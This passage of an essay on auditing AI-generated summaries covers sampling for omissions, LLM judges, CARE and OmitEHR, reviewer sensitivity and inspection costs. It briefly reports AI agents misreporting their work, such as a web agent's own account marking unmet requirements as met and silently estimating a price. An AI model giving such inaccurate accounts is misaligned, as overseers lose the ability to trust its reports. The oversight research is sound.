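Choosing passages by judgement is worthwhile if it catches a decisive error more than one time in four. It probably will, since a decisive error is by definition one that would change the decision. It could still miss errors in details that look routine, such as the number of items in a shopping cart.

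Checking claims at random is better for estimating how many are wrong than checking the most important ones. If a reviewer checked 2,000 of the 8,000 claims at random and found no errors, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most ten of the 8,000 contained an error visible in the cited passage. If they instead checked the 2,000 most important claims and found no errors, they could not put any such limit on the other 6,000.

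## Checking for what the summary left out

Span checks can't find omissions, so the reviewer has to choose passages from the source itself and judge whether each one matters to the decision and whether the summary covers it. Both judgements are necessary because most of a log doesn't matter, and a summary can cover a passage without citing it.

Checking more of the summary is no substitute for checking the source material it left out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study processes that select some items from a collection and set the rest aside, such as a search of a company's files. They prove that checking the selected items, however thoroughly, cannot establish a useful upper limit on how much relevant material is in the rest. The same is true of checking only the passages a summary cites.

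### The elusion test

Lawyers already sample material that a search has discarded. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, and a keyword search or classifier often rules out most of the files before anyone reads them. An elusion test checks a random sample of the discarded files to estimate *elusion*, which Levine (2014) defines in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery* as the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

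*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and that the field developed an "odd fixation" on that number. Some reviewers use a simpler rule called "accept on zero", which passes the search only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

The source passages that an AI summary doesn't cite correspond to the discarded files. Suppose the log of one run in the invented batch has 400 passages and the summary cites four of them. The reviewer draws 60 of the other 396 at random and finds nothing important that the summary left out. If 17 of the 396 contained important omissions, a random sample of 60 would still miss all 17 almost 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the reviewer therefore can't rule out an elusion of 4.3%.

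The test works well when a summariser leaves out a lot. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model label every source sentence in 16 hospital records. The AI summaries did not cover 1,344 of the sentences, and the model labelled 279 of those (21%) as important enough to include. A random sample of 20 uncovered sentences would have had a 99% chance of containing at least one important one.

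A summary can have a low elusion rate and still be poor. Levine gives the example of a collection in which 1% of all documents are relevant and 1% of the discarded ones are too, which means the search did no better than random guessing. Likewise, if a 400-passage log has four important passages and the summary covers two, elusion is only 0.5%, yet half of what matters is missing. *Recall*, the share of the important material that the summary covers, is a more informative measure. Estimating it takes a lot of reading because the reviewer first has to find enough important passages. In Levine's example, if 10% of the collection is relevant, the reviewer has to read about 4,000 documents to find 400 relevant ones.

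Repeating the test until it passes also makes the result look better than it is. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes legal teams that resume the review after a failed test and then draw a new sample, which makes them more likely to stop when a sample happens to look good. The same can happen if a reviewer regenerates a summary after each failure. If every version is equally poor and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 40%.

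### One decisive sentence in a long source

Reading random passages is an unreliable way to find a single missing fact. If only one of the 396 uncited passages contains it, a sample of 60 has a 15% chance of including that passage. A 95% chance requires reading 377 passages.

A cleverer test can't avoid this without some evidence about where the omissions are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out m or more missed items among N₀ discarded ones, an auditor has to check on the order of N₀/m items, even when using earlier results to choose what to check next. With m = 1, that is a large part of the discarded items. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns lawyers that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

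Checking scattered passages is also slow, because the reviewer has to find each one and read around it. Three minutes per passage, the same as for a span check, is a reasonable guess. At that rate, checking twenty passages would take an hour, as long as reading the whole log in order, and would have a 5% chance of including the decisive one. The full 100 hours would cover 2,000 random passages out of 792,000 in the batch, with a 1.8% chance of hitting any of the seven omissions. Reading 100 random logs in full would take the same time and have a 30% chance of including at least one.

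Reviewers can check random passages to measure how complete a summariser's output usually is, but reading whole sources is much better for catching a rare omission. To improve on that, they need a way to identify the passages that matter.

### Asking a model what is missing

The obvious way to find omissions is to have a second model read the source and the summary and report anything missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such models on the kind of clinical notes that AI systems draft from consultations. Their benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

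Existing clinicians' notes could not be treated as complete. An audit of 98 such notes found at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript in every one, so the notes were repaired using facts extracted from the transcripts.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note the lower score. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. Across eight judge designs, paired discrimination was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions. In practice the task is harder, because the reviewer has no complete copy for comparison. When judging single notes, the design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes.

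Fox and colleagues tried telling the judge to check for completeness, asking it eight times, and having an optimiser rewrite the prompt. These changes affected how often the judge raised an alarm but did little to make its alarms more informative. The judge can compare an added sentence with the source, but it has nothing specific to look for when asked "is anything missing?"

Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each against the note recovered part of the loss. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 293 notes with an omission and 112 complete notes.

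| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Models list and grade the facts without seeing the note, then a judge checks each fact | One model with room to reason lists and checks the facts in a single call |
| Notes with any omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
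| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped more than supplying a list of facts. On a smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary judge a list raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a verdict on each fact in a similar list gave 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into one score lost most of the information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. With 2.1% of complete notes wrongly flagged, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

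The ordinary judges may do better with different settings. Most of the tests ran with reasoning switched off, and a larger reasoning budget raised one judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from the Gemini family caught about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging 1–4% of complete ones. Both judges were still much better at spotting added or altered content than omissions.

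Both new methods failed when the note left out a fact where it belonged but restated it elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. This may be the least harmful kind of omission, since a careful reader can still find the fact.

False alarms were much more common on notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of 87 notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of 174 notes without one. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier verification missed. Fox and colleagues then set a stricter threshold for the single prompt, and it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those without one.

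A flag that names the missing fact can save a lot of time. If the benchmark's rates for critical omissions held in the invented batch, the pipeline would flag about 57 runs, including three of the seven with omissions. Looking up each named fact in a three-minute span check would take the reviewer less than three hours in total. The single prompt would flag about 128 runs, including four with omissions, but it gives only a score, so the reviewer would have to read each source in full and would exceed the 100-hour budget.

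Even at the false-alarm rate from the commercial notes, checking the pipeline's flags would take only about 22 hours. However, the pipeline named the missing fact correctly in only 34 of the 45 flagged commercial notes that had verified omissions. Agent logs are longer and messier than consultations, so the pipeline could raise more false alarms and name the wrong fact more often.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

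A long source contains many facts that a good summary should leave out, so an omission checker needs a way to judge importance. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, learned it from clinicians' past choices. They took 5,000 hospital admissions, with an average of 580 source sentences each, and used a language model to mark which sentences the clinician's own summary reflected. They then trained a smaller model to predict those marks. For a new admission, the method has three steps:

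1. The trained model ranks every source sentence by how likely a clinician would be to include its content.
2. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers each of the top 100.
3. The reviewer sees the uncovered sentences, starting with the highest-ranked.

Two clinicians reviewed the first ten candidate omissions for each of 25 admissions without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 (56.4%) as clinically meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71 (28.4%). When a language model judged importance instead, at least one clinician confirmed 83 and both confirmed 17. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost $0.03–0.13 per summary.

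Ten sentences make up less than 2% of an average record, so there is little to read. But the study measured only what share of the candidates were real omissions. It did not measure what share of all omissions the method found, which would have required clinicians to read entire records. The top 100 contained an average of only 52% of the sentences that the language model had marked as belonging in a summary, and omissions further down the ranking never reached the coverage check.

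The confirmation rates may also be too high. Each candidate came with a model-written explanation of its context, which could have swayed the clinicians. Lin and colleagues included no decoys, such as sentences the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate. And a model trained on what clinicians usually include may rank an unusual fact low, even when that fact is decisive.

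### CARE and its guarantee

Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to control how many omissions the reviewer never sees. It gives every source sentence two scores from 0 to 1, one for importance and one for how likely the summary is to have missed it. A sentence reaches the reviewer only if both scores meet their thresholds. CARE sets the thresholds as follows:

1. A strong model, GPT-5, labels each source sentence in a set of calibration documents as important or not, and as covered or not. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover counts as an omission.
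2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores the same sentences. It answers each question five times, and CARE averages the answers.
3. CARE tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that let the most sentences through, and stops at the first pair that fails.
4. Among the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows the reviewer the fewest sentences.

For each document, let L be the number of omissions that CARE fails to show divided by the total number of omissions, or zero if there are none. A pair passes if the calibration documents support, at 95% confidence, the claim that

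average L ≤ 15%.

The 15% limit is adjustable. The method needs at least 19 calibration documents, because the lowest possible p-value with n documents is 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 19. With fewer documents, CARE shows the reviewer the entire source.

CARE has to set its importance and coverage thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an untested coverage threshold, the average share of omissions missed rose to 19–50%.

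| Source | Average source sentences | Sentences shown | Labelled omissions found | Documents with at least one omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26.4% | 90.4% | 2.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital records, for a summary of the stay | 115 | 62.0% | 89.5% | 63.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72.2% | 92.1% | 55.9% |
| Hospital notes, for a discharge summary | 359 | 65.7% | 90.9% | 93.6% |

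CARE found 89–92% of the labelled omissions, and the average share missed per document stayed below 15% on all five datasets. But the guarantee applies only to the average across documents, and 56–94% of the long documents still had at least one omission that CARE did not show. If a record has 20 omissions and CARE shows 19, the share missed is only 5%, even if the missing one would have changed the decision. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could give serious omissions more weight, but they had no clinically validated weights.

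The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels and on new documents resembling the calibration set. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations, CARE missed an average of 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. The sample is small, but it shows how much the result can depend on who decides what is important.

### What high recall costs in reading

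A summary saves time only if checking it takes much less reading than the source. On the three kinds of long document, CARE showed the reviewer 62–72% of the source sentences. For an average discharge summary of about 36 sentences, the reviewer had to read 236 source sentences. The lift on long documents was only 1.3–1.4, compared with 3 or more on the two kinds of short document.

Accepting lower recall makes the reading lighter. Bedi and colleagues also tried thresholds without a guarantee, and for summaries of hospital stays the results were as follows:

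| Thresholds | Sentences shown | Labelled omissions found |
|---|---|---|
| Best balance of hits and false alarms | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Both set at 0.5 | 50.9% | 80.7% |
| CARE | 62.0% | 89.5% |

The formal guarantee adds little to the number of sentences shown. An optimiser without the guarantee, which kept the average share missed under 15% on the calibration documents, showed only 7–8% fewer sentences on the long documents. The main problem is that the scoring model can't separate omitted sentences from the rest well enough. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro did not help with the summaries of hospital stays, although newer models might. Removing duplicates would help in some records, since about 19% of the sentences shown for discharge summaries repeated earlier ones.

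In the invented batch, reading 62–72% of each log would take 37–43 minutes if reading time fell in proportion, so the budget would cover roughly 140–160 runs instead of 100. At CARE's recall, the reviewer would find about 0.5 omissions on average out of the seven, compared with 0.35 from reading full logs. That is a modest gain for a system that needs labelled calibration documents and a model to score every sentence.

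Bedi and colleagues also tested whether CARE helps people review summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors, completed 75 reviews of AI summaries, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. The share of labelled omissions that either the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. Reviews averaged about 11 minutes in both groups.

This measure counts a flag even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a model checked 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without the flags. So the flags showed clinicians more omissions but did not demonstrably improve the final summaries. Seeing more omissions may matter more in a spot check, where one decisive omission is enough to reject a summary, but the reviewer still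 has to recognise it. GPT-5 labelled only 17.7% of the flagged sentences as omissions.

Clinicians in both groups read the full source, so the unchanged review time doesn't show that checking the flags is quick. Bedi and colleagues did not test whether reviewers could safely read only the sentences that CARE selected. The study also used flags from an earlier version of the system and included only hospital records and doctor–patient conversations.

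### Outside medicine

The weakness that Fox and colleagues measured also appears outside medical notes. They cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 benchmark that gave models an original document and an edited version. Models found most insertions, but their scores were 57% lower on average for deletions. The models only had to compare two texts, whereas a reviewer of summaries also has to decide which missing content matters.

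Studies of the remedies cover a narrower range of sources. Fox and colleagues tested theirs on primary and outpatient care consultations, and Lin and colleagues used internal-medicine admissions at one hospital. The CARE study included biomedical articles, the only non-clinical documents in the three studies, and the share of sentences shown was higher for them than for any clinical source. None of the three tested its remedy on contracts or agent trajectories.

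Importance may be harder to define for an agent's work. Hospitals can learn from decades of clinicians' summaries, but few teams are likely to have anything comparable for agent runs. The best monitors of coding sessions, described earlier, pointed to direct evidence of a disputed decision in only just over half of the sessions.

Some omissions also leave no passage to sample. If an agent never opened a required file, its log has no entry for that file, so a reviewer could miss the gap even after reading every sampled passage. To catch it, the reviewer would have to list the original task's requirements and look for each one in both the log and the summary. This applies the list-and-check method to the task instead of the transcript. It seems promising for agents, but the clinical results can't show how well it would work.

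## Errors that reviewers miss while reading the source

A spot check can miss an error because the sample doesn't include it or because the reviewer overlooks it, and auditors distinguish between the two. In the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *sampling risk* is the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of every item, for example because it contains none of the bad ones. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else that can go wrong, including an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document they have examined. A larger sample reduces sampling risk, but an auditor who fails to recognise misstatements would miss them "even if he were to examine all items".

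Nonsampling risk also includes using a procedure that can't find the error, such as looking for omissions with span checks. According to the PCAOB's text in force until an amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. Experiments with people who check AI work give little reason to expect that.

### Reviewer sensitivity in the detection formula

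The detection rates for random sampling assumed d = 1. In practice, the reviewer finds a particular error only if the sample includes that run, which has probability f, and the reviewer then notices the error, which has probability d. The chance of both is f × d, so the chance of finding at least one of K errors is approximately

1 − (1 − f × d)^K.

For 100 readings from the invented batch, this gives 40.1% when d = 1. A reviewer who notices half of the errors has a chance of

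1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^10 = 1 − 0.975^10 = 22.4%.

A reviewer who notices only half the errors in the runs they read (d = 0.5) would have to read about 1,035 of the 2,000 runs, instead of 517, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten errors. A clean sample is also weaker evidence. The rule of three becomes 3/(n × d), so after 100 clean readings the reviewer can't rule out an error rate of 6%, or 120 bad runs. Even after reading all 2,000 runs, the reviewer would still miss about five of the ten errors.

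The formula assumes that noticing one error is independent of noticing another. If all ten errors involve a payment system the reviewer doesn't understand, the reviewer may miss every one, and reading more runs won't help.

### How often reviewers notice errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, which included the food order with the missing item, participants supervised three tasks at once and could view the agent's full log and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached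 the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three displays, and the full log remained available. The Flowchart showed the agent's steps. The Citation display was a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

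| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the display that focused on the process did worst. However, each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and each had only about two dozen judgements of wrong answers.

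The final interface linked the Specification to highlighted passages in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants recognised a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the log, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful difference. Their reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the slight gain came entirely from judging more of the right answers correctly.

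When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface than with the log, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers had prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the log recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

Programmers were also confident about code they should have rejected. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In another four, they noticed it but failed to fix it, which would still count as a detection in a spot check. In 34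 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so the people who use agents most are not necessarily the best people to check them.

A study of physicians by Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had the lowest detection rates. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty replies unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. Five noticed that a reply about a child's supposed stomach bug had overlooked diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication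 of diabetes. Still, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

Fox and colleagues collected published detection rates to compare with those of their AI judges. They put the physicians' rate at about a quarter to a third for both omissions and factual errors. Unlike the AI judges, the physicians were no worse at noticing omissions than factual errors. But they had no source document to compare with the draft, so their rate may underestimate how many errors reviewers catch when they read the full source.

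| Reviewers and material | Items with a hidden error | Errors noticed (d) | Chance of finding at least one error in the invented batch with 100 random readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, replies to patients | 4 in 18 | about 30% | 14% |
| Programmers, code from an agent | 1 in 3 | 45% | 20% |
| Technology employees, answers from a web agent | 1 in 2 | 54% | 24% |

Clinicians who read full sources without CARE's flags highlighted a similar share of omissions, about half. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of an easier task, in which radiologists caught an average of 62% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. So d = 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for an untested reviewer, but individual rates vary widely.

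### Why rare errors are harder to notice

In all three studies in the table, hidden errors were at least 40 times as common as in the invented batch. This probably made them easier to catch, because people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when they reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. In the invented batch, the same fall in d, from 0.93 to 0.70, would reduce the detection probability from 38% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also showed the effect. Like the errors in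 the invented batch, targets in cancer screening and baggage checks are rare, turning up in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

Inattention seems to explain a large part of what reviewers miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they looked for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. The attention of a reviewer who has just read 60 error-free logs in a row may well drift in the same way.

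It is uncertain how well these results carry over to reading. People in a visual search know what they are looking for, but a decisive error in a log can take almost any form. Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine, but their exercise used only one error rate, so it could not test this.

In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to make people less careful.

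The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on the answers helped, but they also produced more false alarms.

Choosing runs by risk score may also reduce the effect. If the top 100 runs contain four errors, the reviewer encounters an average of one error per 25 runs instead of one per 200.

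### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

A team can measure d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, by having someone else put known errors into some of the summaries and counting how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer catches 10 of 20, the estimate is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.7. Narrowing that to 0.4 to 0.6 would take almost 100 planted errors. The team also needs a reliable record of the planted errors so that nobody later acts on a false summary.

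At an hour per reading, 20 planted errors would use a fifth of the budget in the invented batch. That would leave 80 readings for real runs and lower the detection probability at d = 0.5 from 22% to 18%. But planted errors with prompt feedback work much like the bursts of frequent targets, so they may also make the reviewer more alert. If they raised d to 0.625, the 80 readings would catch as many errors as 100 readings at d = 0.5.

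The planted errors have to be plausible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test of an AI model that reviews financial briefs, planted transposed digits and real figures from the wrong place, such as an earlier period or another company. In a summary of an agent's work, the equivalent might be a test result from before the agent's last edit.

Omissions are harder to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If the fact is still in the note, a reviewer who reports no omission may be correct.

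Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the measured d too high. One of Fox and colleagues' AI judges scored 0.94 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.83 on a separate collection curated by physicians, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Nobody has shown that people show the same gap, but it seems prudent to treat the measured d as an optimistic estimate. Teams should also measure d separately for commissions and omissions, and for each reviewer if they can.

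### Adding a second reader

If two people read the same source and each notices an error with probability d, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − d)²,

provided that their misses are independent. For d = 0.5, this is 75%.

Reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In the coding study, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, an average of 41.5%. If we apply the formula to that average, two people together should find 66%. If we apply it to each task separately, they should find 94% in the easy task and 15% in the hard one, an average of 55%. The lower estimate still depends on the two people's misses being independent within each task. The errors that AI reviewers found in Litvak's test were also partly correlated.

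A second reader also doubles the reading time for each run. In the invented batch, 100 hours would allow two readings of 50 runs, and even with independent misses the detection probability would be 17%, compared with 22% for single readings of 100 runs. When errors are rare, the second hour is better spent on a new run. Double reading makes more sense for a few runs where an error would have very serious consequences, since the purpose there is to get each decision right.

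Two readers can also roughly estimate d without planted errors. If the first finds eight errors and the second, working separately, finds four of them, the second reader's d is about 0.5. The estimate is too high if the first reader found mostly easy errors. Since 100 random runs contain only half a decisive error on average, the readers would have to count minor errors too.

### Reading with a specific question

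In the coding study, participants did more than run the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. Whether they fixed the defect depended more on what they checked than on whether they checked. In 40 tasks they examined something that could go wrong under the stated requirements, and they fixed the defect in 26 of them. In the other 31 they relied on the automatic checks or did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code, and they fixed the defect in two.

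One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but revealed nothing. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund exposed the defect immediately, because the balance should have been zero. Better programmers probably thought of better tests, so the questions may not be the only reason participants found defects. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

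A reviewer can answer specific questions from an agent's log more easily than a general one like "does this look right?" Two examples are "did the agent run the tests after its last edit?" and "where did this price come from?" Asking the second would have revealed that the aquarium ticket price was an estimate.

Questions about where a claim came from are especially useful because the original mistake often occurs long before the result. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, which a careful reader could have found. The agents ignored that evidence in 88% of those cases. A reviewer who reads only the last part of a log will often see an agent working competently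 from a false premise.

Reading the source before the summary might also help, because a reader who already has the agent's version in mind may look for confirmation of it. But the reviewer then starts a long log with no guide to what matters. It takes less effort to check the log against a list of the task's requirements, as suggested earlier for finding omissions, and read the summary last. This resembles the Specification display, except that the reviewer ticks off the requirements. Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested the order of reading, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

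### When fewer careful readings find more

Asking questions like these takes time, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time has to read fewer runs. Suppose that in the invented batch, d is 0.2 for a hurried 30-minute reading, 0.5 for an hour and 0.8 for two hours. Suppose also that the top 50 runs by risk score contain three errors, the top 100 contain four and the top 200 contain five.

| Time per run | Runs read | d | Errors found in random runs, on average | Chance of finding at least one in random runs | Errors found in top-ranked runs, on average |
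|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 200 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 18.3% | 1.0 |
| 60 minutes | 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 22.4% | 2.0 |
| 120 minutes | 50 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 18.3% | 2.4 |

When runs are chosen at random, the best plan is the one with the highest d per minute. Halving the reading time helps only if d falls by less than half, so hurried reading would be better if its d were 0.3 instead of 0.2. When runs are ranked, careful reading has a further advantage, because the extra runs a hurried reviewer checks are lower in the ranking, where errors are rarer.

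These values of d are invented, and a team would have to measure its own with planted errors at each reading speed. The coding study does not settle whether more time helps reviewers catch errors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. Forcing people to slow down did not help in Wolfe and colleagues' searches, so requiring every review to last an hour would probably achieve little unless reviewers also had specific questions to answer.

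## How often to check, and when to change the rate

A careful reading takes an hour or more, so a team has to decide how many to do. The right number depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and it changes when the AI system or its work changes.

### When a reading pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a run contains a decisive error, L the loss that finding the error would prevent, and c the cost of a full reading. A reading exposes an error with probability p × d, where d is reviewer sensitivity, so it pays for itself when

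p × d × L > c.

Suppose an hour of the reviewer's time costs $100. In the invented batch, p is 0.5%, and a typical reviewer might have d = 0.5. The threshold loss is 100 / (0.005 × 0.5) = $40,000. A random reading is not worth the cost if the worst outcome is two days of code repairs, but it is if an error could expose a customer database.

L includes only the loss the reviewer can still prevent. If an agent has already sent a payment that nobody can reverse, L may be close to zero, however large the payment was. Reading the log before the payment goes out is worth much more than reading it afterward.

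The rule also shows where to stop in a ranked list. The table uses the ranking from the previous section.

| Runs, by risk score | Decisive errors | p | Loss above which a reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3 | 6% | $3,333 |
| 51–100 | 1 | 2% | $10,000 |
| 101–200 | 1 | 1% | $20,000 |
| 201–2,000 | 5 | 0.28% | $72,000 |

If each error would cost $15,000, the reviewer should read the top 100 runs and stop, even though reading runs at random would lose money. Span checks also become worthwhile at a lower error cost than random readings. If each check costs $5 and the reviewer picks the right claim 60% of the time, one check per summary pays when an error would cost more than about $11,000.

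A cheap automatic screen can reduce the number of readings. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a system that screens AI agents' work before a costlier review by a language model. The screen saves money when it costs less than (1 − e) times the price of a review, where e is the share of items it sends to review. GLM-5.3, the best of the monitors described earlier at telling good sessions from bad, would send about 16% of the invented batch to review, so it would save money if it cost less than $84 a run. This calculation doesn't account for the errors the screen misses, and GLM-5.3 would miss almost half of them.

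### Reading everything or nothing

Many teams compromise by reading a small share of everything, such as 5%. If they know the error rate and it stays constant, this is never the cheapest plan, except when the costs and benefits are exactly equal. At a sampling rate of f, the average cost per run is

f × c + p × L × (1 − f × d).

Each percentage point added to f changes this cost by the same amount, so the cheapest rate is always 0% or 100%. If L is $50,000 in the invented batch, reading all 2,000 runs costs $200,000 and prevents an average of $250,000 in losses. The net gain is $50,000, compared with $2,500 from reading 5%. If L is $20,000, reading everything loses $100,000 and reading 5% loses $5,000, so reading nothing is cheapest.

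The statistician W. Edwards Deming set out this all-or-none rule for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested every circuit and wasted about $17.76 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

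Deming's rule depends on four assumptions:

- The company is considering only one kind of part.
- It tests every finished product.
- A bad part always makes the product fail the test, and a good part never does.
- Replacement parts are available.

The second and third assumptions are doubtful for AI summaries. The television maker knew that a bad circuit would cost $30 because the final test would catch it. A decision based on a false summary may never get a final test, so the error could do far more damage than anyone expects.

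The rule also requires a stable error rate. Papadakis, a quality supervisor who applied it to several manufacturing processes, calls it a critical assumption that the process is continuously monitored with control charts and that no batches are made while it is out of control. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes enough to stop inspecting everything. In several of Papadakis's cases, they did not manage this for a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

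Even "no inspection" therefore requires some sampling. As SPC for Excel points out, a company still has to inspect enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Suppose L is $20,000 and a model update raises the error rate in the invented batch from 0.5% to 5%. Reading everything would now save a net $800,000, but a reviewer who reads nothing would not know that. Even with d = 0.5, a reviewer who read a random sample of 100 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. At the old rate, that sample costs $5,000 more than it saves on average, a reasonable price for the warning.

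### Giving credit for other safeguards

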